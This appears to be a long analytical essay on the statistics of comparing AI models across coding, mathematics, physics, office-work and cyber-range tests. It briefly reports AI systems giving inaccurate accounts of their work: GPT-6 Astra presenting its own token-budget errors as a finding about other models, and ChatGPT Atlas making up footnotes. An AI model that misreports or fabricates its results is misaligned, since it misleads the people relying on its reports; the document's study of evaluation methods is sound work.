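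How strongly the lower price favours Fable 5.1 depends on how much a failure costs. Fable 5.1 saves about $71 per hundred runs, but the results on 21 tasks can't rule out that it fails up to about nine more of them than Opus 5. In that worst case, it would save only about $8 per extra failure, far less than the cost of an engineer's time to find and repair a bad change. The data are equally compatible with nine fewer failures, so on average the cheaper model is still the better choice. Someone who cannot accept that many extra failures should test more tasks before switching. The appropriate check is a non-inferiority test, the half of the equivalence test that checks whether the cheaper model is worse by more than the margin.

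The price advantage also has to hold for the work in question. On the Fizzy requests at maximum effort, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 each passed 19 of 60 runs. Opus 5 cost $902 and took a median of 33 minutes per run, while Fable 5.1 cost $1,146 and took 45 minutes. Fable 5.1 also passed 19 runs at its default setting for $548, making that the cheapest of the three options.

Other measures can help choose between tied models if the tester also counts them by task. Kryukov and Petrov recorded how often each model used the intended Rails feature without being told to, because teams have to maintain any code a model writes in its place. Fable 5.1 used the feature in 26 of 63 runs and Opus 5 in 20. Each task depends on a single feature, so the six extra runs could come from only two tasks.

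## Ten unpublished proofs and fifty physics calculations

Software tests decided which runs passed on the Rails tasks, and anyone can run those tests again. Most mathematical proofs need a human reader who knows the field, and even that reader may miss an error or disagree with another expert. With only ten problems, a different verdict on one proof can change which model wins.

First Proof, a project that eleven mathematicians launched in February 2026, tests AI systems on research problems with unpublished proofs. Each of the first ten problems came up in the research of one of the eleven, who had already proved the result in roughly five pages or less. The subjects range from algebraic topology to numerical linear algebra. Problem 4, one of the easier ones to state, is to determine whether a certain inequality holds for every pair of polynomials whose roots are all real.

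### How the mathematicians sealed the answers

Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published the questions in *First Proof* on February 5 and posted the answers in encrypted form. They released the readable answers just before midnight, Pacific time, on February 13, so for about a week the questions were public but nobody outside the project could read the answers. Encrypting answers in advance also lets anyone who kept the encrypted file and later gets the key check that the answers haven't changed.

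The questions were not completely secret. The mathematicians had tried about 20 candidate questions on models from Google and OpenAI, and although they switched off data sharing, Google keeps such queries for three days and OpenAI for 30. The queries would have exposed the questions but not the proofs. Abouzaid and colleagues also declined to call the set a benchmark, because ten questions are too few and they had no formal scheme for grading replies.

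### Two teams and two procedures

OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems at midnight, one minute after the release. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the attempts came from an internal model that was still in training. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry an approach that had looked promising, and asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs after experts commented on them. Staff also passed drafts between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts. The model changed during the week. An early version solved problems 9 and 10, a later one solved 6, and two days after that the model solved 4.

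Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, a research agent that runs on its Gemini 3 Deep Think model. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter procedure. The team pasted in the questions unaltered, ran two versions of the agent (A and B), and used a fixed prompt to check and typeset the output. Nobody helped with the mathematics. The team then used their own expertise to choose between the two solutions to each problem, and e-mailed the solutions to the organisers 52 minutes before the release. Aletheia offered no solution to problems 1, 3, 4 and 6. Its designers intended it to do this when it could not find a convincing one.

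Google and OpenAI each arranged their own grading. Google consulted at least two academic mathematicians per problem, some of them partly affiliated with the company, and counted a proof as correct if it was publishable after minor revisions. OpenAI relied on expert feedback and listed five proofs as having "a high chance of being correct".

### Six problems against five

Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* gives the same totals as the companies, six for Google and five for OpenAI. The problem numbers are more informative than these totals.

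| Outcome | Problems | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Both solved | 5, 9, 10 | 3 |
| Only Google solved | 2, 7, 8 | 3 |
| Only OpenAI solved | 4, 6 | 2 |
| Neither solved | 1, 3 | 2 |

The two systems' results differ on five of the ten problems, and those five split 3–2, so the sign test gives a p-value of 1. Together, the systems solved eight of the ten.

Even the ranking depends on two arguable verdicts. OpenAI at first believed its proof of problem 2 was also correct, but withdrew the claim after studying the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. If that proof had held up, the score would have been 6–6. Five of the seven experts who read Google's proof of problem 8 accepted it. The other two thought one step needed more detail, though none of the seven found an error. If those two had prevailed, the score would have been 5–5. With both changes, OpenAI would have won 6–5.

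Google's total also benefits from two attempts. Version A solved four problems (2, 5, 9 and 10) and version B solved five (2, 7, 8, 9 and 10), so neither version alone would have beaten OpenAI. OpenAI had several attempts at some problems too, so it is hard to say what an equal number of attempts would have produced.

Version A's error on problem 7 was hard to spot. Its proof applied a rule about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes the shape of a space, without showing that the rule's conditions were met. The automatic check returned the proof for repairs, then passed it. The official comments on the problem warn of this fallacy. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a later study of automated proof checking, confirms that A's proof is invalid and B's is valid. In that study, GPT-5.4 had trouble refuting A's proof precisely, and an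 unguided checker could easily flag a harmless assumption that specialists make by convention.

### Two stricter rounds

For the second round, in June, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran every system themselves on ten new problems (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). They allowed no human help and admitted only public models and harnesses that call them. Two or three expert referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it. A solution passed if they found it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, only OpenAI and three academic groups agreed to the stricter rules, so OpenAI and Google did not compete again.

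| System | Problems passed | Number | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot harness (UCLA) | 1, 2, 6, 7, 9 | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 1, 2, 6, 7, 9 | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 7 | 1 | $1,014 |

The UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed the same five problems. The harness runs on the same OpenAI model, so real similarity is a likely explanation, and if so, a buyer would have little reason to pay forty times as much. But with only ten matching results, there could still be as many as 26% of such problems that only one system would pass, at 95% confidence. Among the failed attempts, the referees asked for major revisions to UCLA's answer to problem 8 and rejected ChatGPT's, and they did the reverse on problem 10.

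ProofCouncil beat Momus on five problems and lost none, for a p-value of 0.063. It submitted nothing on problem 6, because repeated server errors at OpenAI outlasted the harness's time limit. The organisers think it plausible that the lost solution would have been essentially flawless. A pass there would have made the split 6–0 and the p-value 0.031, below the usual 0.05 threshold. Momus was also unlucky, as its developers reported timeouts that corrupted at least four calls. The organisers had tried the problems beforehand on several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, on which Momus runs. None of those models solved any of the final ten, so Momus faced only problems that its base model had already failed at least once.

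The referees graded blind but still had to use judgement. They separated minor from major revisions by asking whether they would trust a competent mathematician to fix the error without a further check. They also had to decide whether to accept a partial answer to Problem 3, which was to find the values of a probability *p* for which a certain inequality holds. Even the problem's contributors had proved the inequality only for very small values of *p*. ProofCouncil settled some other cases and passed. If the referees had demanded a complete answer, it would have dropped to five problems and tied with UCLA and OpenAI.

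In October, First Proof (2026) announced the results of a third round, with ten more problems and negative marks for wrong answers. ProofCouncil, now built on GPT-6 Astra among other models, solved nine problems for $1,888. Astra alone solved seven for $36. Given these totals, the problems that only one of them solved could split 2–0 or 3–1 in ProofCouncil's favor, with p-values of 0.5 and 0.63. Adding June's 2–1 split between ProofCouncil and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro makes it 4–1 or 5–2, which is still weak evidence. A harness that spends fifty times as much plausibly gets better results than a single query, but 20 problems are too few to show how much better.

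The announcement also says that ProofCouncil solved two more problems than in June. That implies a June score of seven, one more than in the published verdicts. First Proof therefore seems to have credited the solution that the server errors prevented.

Ten problems can establish a very large difference. Humanize, a harness around the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none in October, while ProofCouncil solved nine and Astra solved seven. The p-values for their differences from Humanize are 0.004 and 0.016. First Proof concluded that open-weight systems are far behind. The result is strong evidence about Humanize, but one entrant is weak evidence about open-weight systems in general.

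### Fifty calculations in physics

Grading a numerical answer requires a correct answer key, but no referee has to read an argument. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations collected from specialists in theoretical physics. Many adapt a calculation from a recent paper, for example by changing the number of dimensions. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. When the natural answer was a formula, the testers gave values for all the quantities in it and asked for a number that would be hard to guess.

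They ran five agents once on every problem with web search and once without it.

| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, Astra missed only one problem, which no other agent solved either, so none of them could win a task against it. Astra solved 15 problems that Gemini missed (p = 0.00006) and three that Opus missed (p = 0.25). On one of those three, Opus took its starting data from a related paper instead of from the question. On another, it drew a wrong conclusion about how fast a series converges. On the third, it repeatedly hit the limit on output length and returned nothing, although it had solved that problem without web search. A second run might well have narrowed the gap, and the two agents tied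 without web search.

The two lowest-placed agents changed places between the settings. Much of GLM's lower score with web search comes from a sign error made early in a set of linked problems on electronic structure and carried into later answers. Counting those problems as separate tasks counts one mistake several times.

The table shows the scores after the answer key was corrected. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they took these cases back to the specialists, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions, and in every such case Astra's answer was right.

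The corrected key is probably very accurate. Astra matched it on 49 of the 50 problems, and an agent and a specialist who reach the same hard-to-guess number are unlikely to have made the same mistake. The remaining problem is unusual because it asks for a differential equation that reproduces a curve in a figure, and its solution depends on a loose reading of some terms in the question. After the final runs, an automated review found two more questions that did not fully specify their conventions, and the testers adjusted the key to allow for the agents' choices.

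Rechecking only one model's failures can bias the comparison, because that model's score can rise but never fall. Testers should re-mark every model against each corrected answer and recheck the other models' failures just as carefully.

### How one wrong verdict changes the order

Suppose a test has ten tasks and each verdict has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are right is

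0.95¹⁰ = 0.60

which leaves about a 40% chance of at least one error. A comparison of two models involves 20 verdicts, and the chance of at least one error among them is 64%.

If model A really solves one more task than model B, an error in any of nine of the 20 verdicts would widen A's lead, and an error in any of the other 11 would narrow it, whether the true score is 5–4 or 9–8. Overall, there is a 23% chance that the published result is a tie and a 7% chance that B appears to win. If A really leads by two tasks, the chance that the lead disappears or reverses is about 8%. Choosing the tasks and running the models add further random variation.

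An error in an answer key affects both models at once, unlike a slip in marking. If both give the right answer, both lose credit and the gap stays the same. If only A is right, A loses its point, and if B made the same mistake as whoever wrote the key, B gains one, which moves the gap by two. Faulty keys therefore tend to hurt the stronger model. If uncorrected errors in the physics key had affected the three problems that separate Astra from Opus, the two agents would have tied at 46 with web search as well.

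### Errors that surface in public tests

The specialists corrected the physics answer key after a model's answers prompted the testers to consult them. Outsiders can also check a public test for other reasons. The clearest examples are OpenAI's two audits of variants of SWE-bench, a test built from past bug fixes and code changes in real projects.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that each passed a review by three engineers. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers looked again at 138 of them and found material issues in 82, which is 59.4% of the 138 and 16% of the full set. OpenAI chose the 138 because its o3 model had failed to solve them consistently in 64 runs, so the share of tasks with material issues in the full set is probably lower than 59.4%.

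In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require details that the description leaves out. One task is to write a tool that reads Python's type hints, but the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features that aren't in the description. For one of these tasks, the original change fixed three bugs, but the description covers only one.

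A model that has seen the original fix in training can pass faulty tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and all the frontier models OpenAI probed could reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes. A faulty test can therefore give a contaminated model an advantage over one that writes an equally good fix without having seen the original.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later retracted that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) dates to July, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. AI agents with a human supervisor identified 200 broken tasks among the 731 public ones, and a panel of engineers identified 249. Some tests reject good solutions, and others accept incomplete ones. The best models had already passed 80.3%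 of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten points of that score came from broken tasks.

OpenAI competes on these tests, so it may benefit when people discount them, but readers can check the tasks it names. The audit did not cover SWE-Bench Pro's unpublished tasks, and outsiders cannot tell whether those have the same faults.

A private test built in the same way would probably have similar faults. If each of ten tasks drawn from a company's code history had a 30% chance of being broken, the chance that all ten worked would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Testers can catch some faults themselves. Vrdoljak and colleagues, who keep 76 of their 100 coding tasks private, accept a task only if its grader gives the reference solution full marks and the untouched code zero. For 35 tasks, they also check that the grader accepts a different valid solution. These checks address the faults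 that OpenAI found, but readers have to trust the testers' account of the checks on the 76 private tasks.

### Secrecy with an end date

A test can be kept secret until the systems have taken it and then opened for inspection. First Proof publishes each round after the systems have answered, so they cannot have trained on the published solutions. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) links to the human and AI solutions, the referees' reports, the logs and the harnesses' source code. Anyone who disagrees with a verdict can read the proof and the referees' reasons. In the first round, the official commentary helped overturn OpenAI's claim about problem 2 within a week.

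That round also showed the weakness of keeping only the answers secret. Nobody could verify how much human help an entrant had used, and OpenAI remarked that a suitable university department could conceivably solve many of the problems in a week. In the later rounds, the organisers therefore tested the systems themselves and published the questions only with the results.

Once a set is public, it loses most of its value for testing later models. A solution to one of the physics problems was published soon after the experiments. Replacing a set is slow. First Proof estimates that a typical mathematician might produce a few suitable questions a year. New problems also make it hard to compare rounds. ProofCouncil's rise from six problems to nine reflects better models, but perhaps also an easier set, even though the third round allowed proofs of up to 12 pages instead of eight.

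A single tester with a few private tasks could use the same method. Before running any model, the tester would publish a cryptographic hash of the tasks and answers, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. After replacing the tasks with new ones, the tester would release the old file along with every result. Readers could then look for faulty tasks and check that the tester had not dropped tasks with inconvenient results.

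## Two models at 65% on one organisation's office work

Most office work has no single right answer and can't be judged simply valid or invalid, as a mathematical proof can. An accurate chart can still be useless if it is too crowded to read. To score such work, testers usually write a rubric, a list of requirements for a good result, and count how many the output meets.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, tests models on its staff's regular tasks in its Epoch Automation Reports. It judges the output by the standards it expects of employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (October 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, each meeting an average of 65% of rubric items. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could leave the task to the model.

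Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. Each had one attempt per task and no human help.

### Eleven single attempts

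Eleven tasks are an even smaller sample than the 21 Rails tasks. If the per-task difference between two models' scores again has a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the average difference is 25/√11, or about 7.5 points. When two models have the same average score, the 95% interval for the difference between them then extends about 17 points either way. Tasks from the same area also resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

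Epoch AI usually repeats its tests on standard benchmarks, running most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 55%, plus or minus 3 points, across those runs, compared with the 65% reported at its release. Epoch attributes the gap to differences in test setup. Repeating the office tasks would take far more work, but with only one attempt at each, nobody can tell whether a failure is typical or unlucky.

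Neither summary says who graded the output or whether the graders knew which model had produced it. A grader who expects more from one company's model can bias the ranking. Graders who judge all AI output more harshly than a colleague's work would not change the ranking, but they would make every model look less ready for the job. Hiding the models' names prevents only the first problem. To prevent the second, a tester would have to mix in employees' work without telling the graders which was which.

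### What an average over five kinds of work hides

Two models with the same average can be good at quite different things. The scores in this table are invented. The last column shows the average lead over the other four areas.

| Area | Model A | Model B | Result without this area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic design | 45% | 60% | A leads by 3.75 points |
| Short research reports | 65% | 65% | Tie |
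| Interactive data tools | 85% | 75% | B leads by 2.5 points |
| Data center research | 75% | 65% | B leads by 2.5 points |
| Research design | 55% | 60% | A leads by 1.25 points |
| All five | 65% | 65% | |

The last column follows a simple rule. Suppose two models tie on the average of five equally weighted areas, and A leads by d points in one of them. Over the other four areas together, A must then trail by d points, so without the first area

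A's average lead = −d/4

If two models tie overall but score differently in one area, leaving out that area puts the model that did worse there ahead. This applies to Fable 5.1 and Astra, whatever their scores in each area, if Epoch weights the five areas equally. Their overall scores both round to 65%, so they can differ by up to a point, but this matters only for small leads. If either model leads by more than 5 points in an area, it falls behind when that area is left out.

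The weights can also decide the result. Eleven tasks don't divide evenly into five areas, so an average over tasks gives some areas more weight than an average over areas does. If the data tools area in the invented example had three tasks and every other area had two, Model A would lead by 0.9 points in the average over tasks. The same output could produce a tie or a narrow win depending on how the scores are averaged, which most readers would never notice.

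An average and a count of wins can also give different results. Suppose one model scores 4 points higher than the other on nine of the 11 tasks and 18 points lower on the remaining two. Their averages are equal, but the first model wins 9–2, with a sign-test p-value of 0.065. Which summary is better depends on the buyer. A buyer who reviews every output might prefer the model that is usually a little better, while one who can't tolerate a bad failure might prefer the other.

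There is good evidence that the two leaders have different strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 164 for software engineering and Fable 5.1 scored 167 on indexes that Epoch compiles from many benchmarks. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics. Epoch's office tasks include plenty of coding and data analysis but no research mathematics, so these scores suggest that Fable 5.1 would do relatively well on the data tools, though they don't help predict how either model would do on graphic design.

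Artificial Analysis (2026) found a tie of this kind in real data. On AA-Briefcase, its test of office work, Fable 5.1 has an Elo rating of 1,694 and Claude Opus 5 has 1,685. The nine-point gap means Fable 5.1 has an expected score of 51.3% head to head, and the firm calls the two models effectively tied. But Fable 5.1 did better on quality of analysis and meeting the rubric, and worse elsewhere.

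### Ranking models and judging them against a standard

Ranking two models requires estimating the difference between them, which may be small. A tester deciding whether a model is good enough for a job instead compares its work with a fixed standard, and a few tasks can be enough if the work falls far short.

Epoch AI began with only three tasks. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over parts of his own job to AI in February 2026. A task counted as done if the output was good enough for Ho to use. Claude Code rebuilt the website of an economic model with over forty parameters, but many of the rebuilt version's predictions differed widely from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article, but after two rounds of feedback totalling about forty comments, it still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again.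 ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text of an article to the newsletter platform Substack but made up the footnotes.

These trials can't rank the models, because Ho used different models for each task and sometimes switched after one failed. They show that none of these tools could take over these three tasks at the time. Ho also chose tasks that would be fairly hard for AI, so the failures are weak evidence of how AI would do on the easier parts of the job.

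The October result is similar but rests on more tasks. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it. That is enough to rule out leaving this work to the model unsupervised. But a model that produces no acceptable output in 11 tasks may still be able to do as many as 24% of such tasks, at 95% confidence.

A positive verdict would need much more evidence. By the same calculation, a model that passed all 11 tasks could still fail up to 24% of similar ones. Few employers would accept that failure rate without someone checking the work.

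Asking whether a model's work would need revision is a harsher test than asking whether it is worse than an employee's first attempt, because editors often revise employees' first drafts too. Ho notes that colleagues' comments improve his own articles. A fair comparison would require employees to do the same tasks under the same conditions. Epoch did have a designer attempt one of the graphics. The designer made a clean, simple graph, while Fable 5.1 made a cluttered one despite having many examples of Epoch's style.

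The Remote Labor Index applies this comparison to real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web applications. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the index reports how often human evaluators find the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. Anthropic (2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reports scores of about 21% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.3% for the newer Fable 5.2. Astra's score is compatible with its failure at Epoch, because a model that succeeds on 21% of tasks would still fail 11 in a row about one time in 13.

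### Why 65% of the rubric is not 65% of the job

In a rubric average, points for easy items can offset failures on important ones, and Hong and colleagues suspect that this happened. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments.

GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment, in which it had to test other language models, shows how much a single mistake can matter. Astra set the models' token budget, the limit on how much text they may produce, too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities.

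The error is easy to make in any comparison of models. Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right whenever it finishes. If 22% of its runs stop early and the tester counts them as wrong, its score is

0.78 × 0.80 = 0.62

or 62%. A model that writes long chains of reasoning loses more runs to the limit than one that answers briefly, so a tight budget can also reverse a ranking. A careful researcher who sees a fifth of the runs come back empty will look at them before drawing conclusions. Astra probably earned credit for the parts of the experiment that it did properly, but its main conclusion was wrong, and a reader who trusted it would have been better off without the report.

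We can't tell from one attempt how often Astra makes this mistake. The two published examples also don't help to rank the leaders, because Astra's is about an experiment and Fable 5.1's is about a graphic.

The gap between 65% and an acceptable result is also larger than it looks. If a rubric had 20 essential items and a model met each with the same probability, independently of the others, a model at 65% per item would almost never meet all 20. At 95% it would meet them all 36% of the time, and it would need about 99.5% to do so nine times out of ten. Real items differ in importance, and failures tend to occur together, so these figures exaggerate the difficulty. But they show why a model's rubric score can rise for a long time before users can stop checking its work, and why the number of usable results may then increase quickly.

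### Dropping a task once a model can do it

All the tasks come from Epoch, which publishes research, data and graphics about AI. A law firm or a hospital would have chosen different ones. Mantell and Stewart report that the leading closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and fell short on those requiring broader judgement. The average score therefore depends partly on how many tasks of each kind Epoch included. Its selection is reasonable for deciding what Epoch itself can automate.

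The set of tasks also changes as the models improve. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart task because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart in one try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing the task makes sense for a test meant to find the remaining obstacles, but the published average no longer includes the only one on which a model had succeeded.

If the 11 tasks are those that remained, the effect on the verdict is easy to estimate. With the chart task, Fable 5.1 would have one acceptable result in 12 instead of none in 11, and the upper limit on the share of such tasks it can do would rise from 24% to 34%. If it scored 100% on the chart and tasks have equal weight, its average would rise to

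(11 × 65 + 100) / 12 = 67.9

Removing the task could also have affected the tie. With it included, Fable 5.1 would have led by 1.7 points if Astra's chart had met 80% of the rubric, but the two would still have tied if Astra had also scored 100%. Removing tasks because one model can do them puts that model at a disadvantage against any rival that does worse on them. First Proof's screening of its problems put Momus at a similar disadvantage.

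Dropping a task affects comparisons over time more. Suppose Fable 5.1's 67.9% on 12 tasks is the published score, and Epoch then drops the chart task. A later model that scored 2 points higher than Fable 5.1 on each of the remaining 11 tasks would average 67%, so it would appear slightly worse. And if Epoch removes every task as soon as some model can do it, no model will ever score close to 100%, however much of the work it can do.

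Statistical offices have the same problem with price indexes when a product disappears from shops. They compare neighbouring periods using only the products available in both, then link the changes. A tester can do the same by comparing each new model with the previous one on the tasks both attempted. Publishing the list of retired tasks next to the average would also help, because it shows what the models have learned to do.

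In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the successors of the October leaders. None met Epoch's standard for employees, so the October verdict also holds for a newer generation of models. The result doesn't show which of the two leaders ranks higher, because a model fails whether it misses the standard narrowly or by a wide margin.

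### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were also roughly tied at the top of a very different measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models over time, as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains. A plain average would not work, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models have taken all of them. The usual solution is to estimate the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together:

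expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The curve is the same as in Elo ratings, with a benchmark in place of the second player. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still share a scale if other models' results link those benchmarks. A benchmark that every model has mastered can stay in the index without distorting it much.

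The scale has no natural zero and no passing mark. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists GPT-5 at exactly 150 and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at exactly 130, with no error range for either, because these two scores define the scale. A score of 169 therefore compares a model with other models but doesn't show whether a graphic is fit to publish.

The same table shows that the ranking of neighbouring models was uncertain in late 2025. Gemini 3 Pro led with 154.0 and a range of 151.5 to 158.4, while GPT-5.2 had 152.0 and a range of 149.0 to 157.0. Two models with overlapping ranges may still differ, because they share much of the uncertainty and it partly cancels in a direct comparison. In November 2026 Epoch changed its method to allow such comparisons. Barry (2026) adds in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new method gives a sounder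 estimate of the uncertainty.

The new version has a weakness in how it handles perfect scores. Under the formula above, a perfect score would require infinite capability, so the calculation has to replace 100% with something slightly lower. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, criticised the index for depending on this choice. Replacing 100% with 99.9% instead of 99% raises the implied capability on that benchmark by as much as an improvement from 50% to 91% would. This mainly affects the leading models, which get perfect scores most often.

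The index can move by as much as the gap between two models, even without a change of method. Lee gives overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. Mantell and Stewart report that by October 23 the scores were 169 and 166.

### What two near-ties add up to

The index uses far more data than the office tasks and is better for ranking models. But its benchmarks favour work that a computer can mark, and developers sometimes train their models with such tests in mind. The office tasks cover work that is harder to mark, and they compare it with a standard that an employer uses.

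When two models score close together on both measures, the agreement slightly strengthens the case that they are similar. For example, someone who has seen only the index might think there is a 68% chance that the October leaders' office scores differ by less than 5 points. This corresponds to a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5 points. The observed tie on 11 tasks, with its standard error of 7.5 points, raises the probability to 77%. The increase is small because unequal models would often nearly tie on only 11 tasks.

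The index also averages scores for different skills, so two models that nearly tie on it can be further apart on another mix of work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance, law and biology. They chose fields where they expect the best models to matter most and left out others, such as government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, while Fable 5.2 was capable but expensive. A company that mainly writes software should give the result in that field more weight than the overall ranking.

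## Ten attempts at one simulated network attack

In spring 2026, a widely reported comparison of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in cybersecurity was based largely on one long task, which each model attempted ten times. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, often before their release, ran the tests.

The task is a cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing attacks. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a small company's network, and taking it over requires 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, was the first model to finish the range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, reported that it finished in three of ten attempts.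 At the end of that month, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished in two of ten. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported three of ten for GPT-5.5 and six of ten for a newer version of Mythos.

| Model | Reported | Attempts completed | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
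| GPT-5.5 | At its launch | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | End of April | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

The launch figure for GPT-5.5 comes from the system card, the safety report that OpenAI published with the model.

The intervals are of the "exact" Clopper–Pearson kind. The lower limit is the success rate at which a model would complete at least the observed number of attempts 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the rate at which it would complete at most that number 2.5% of the time. For a model with no successes in ten attempts, the upper limit p has a simple formula:

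(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/10) = 0.31

A tester who wants only an upper limit can put the whole 5% chance of error on that side, which lowers the limit to 26%. Wilson intervals are narrower, at 6% to 51% for two successes and 11% to 60% for three, but they overlap almost as much.

### Fisher's exact test

The sign test compares two models across several tasks. Here there is only one task, and nothing links GPT-5.5's fourth attempt to Mythos's fourth. Fisher's exact test suits this case. In the April results, the two models completed five of their 20 attempts. If they were equally reliable, those five successes could have fallen on any five of the 20 attempts with equal probability. The chance that exactly k of them belong to GPT-5.5 is therefore

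C(10, k) × C(10, 5 − k) / C(20, 5)

For k = 2 this is 45 × 120 / 15,504, or 0.35. A 3–2 split the other way has the same probability, and every other split is less likely. The p-value is the total probability of all splits that are no more likely than the observed one. Here that includes every possible split, so p = 1.

The May results, with six successes against three, look more decisive. Nine successes among 20 attempts can fall in 167,960 ways, and the sum over splits at least this favourable to Mythos is

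(25,200 + 5,400 + 450 + 10) / 167,960 = 0.185, and doubled, 0.37

Two equally reliable models would differ by three or more successes in over a third of comparisons like this one. With uniform priors, the probability that Mythos is the more reliable model on this range is 68% given the April results and 90% given the May results. The May figure is a fair reason to expect the newer Mythos to be more reliable, but the size of any advantage is very uncertain.

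If the true success rates were 20% and 30%, a tester would need about 310 attempts by each model for an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05. For rates of 30% and 60%, about 50 attempts each would be enough. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full-length attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 costs roughly $85. At that price, 310 attempts would cost about $26,000 per model.

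### What repeating one task can measure

More attempts would give a better estimate of how reliably each model finishes The Last Ones under AISI's conditions, but no evidence about other networks, just as extra runs of the Rails tasks could not replace extra tasks. AISI treats comparisons on its ranges as weaker evidence than comparisons on its shorter tasks because it has only a few ranges.

Counting steps gives partial credit to attempts that fall short. Mythos averaged 22 of the 32 steps in April and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. GPT-5.5 reached about 22, so it was level with Mythos on this measure too. But the steps form a chain, and an attempt that stalls at step 11 provides no evidence about the later ones, so the 32 steps provide much less evidence than 32 separate tasks would.

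Like a rubric of essential items, a chain of steps magnifies small differences in reliability. If a model passes each of the 32 steps independently with the same probability q, it finishes the range with probability q³². To finish 30% of the time, it needs a q of 96.3%, and to finish 60% of the time, it needs 98.4%. Real steps vary in difficulty, so a model might also double its completion rate by getting past a single step that used to stop it.

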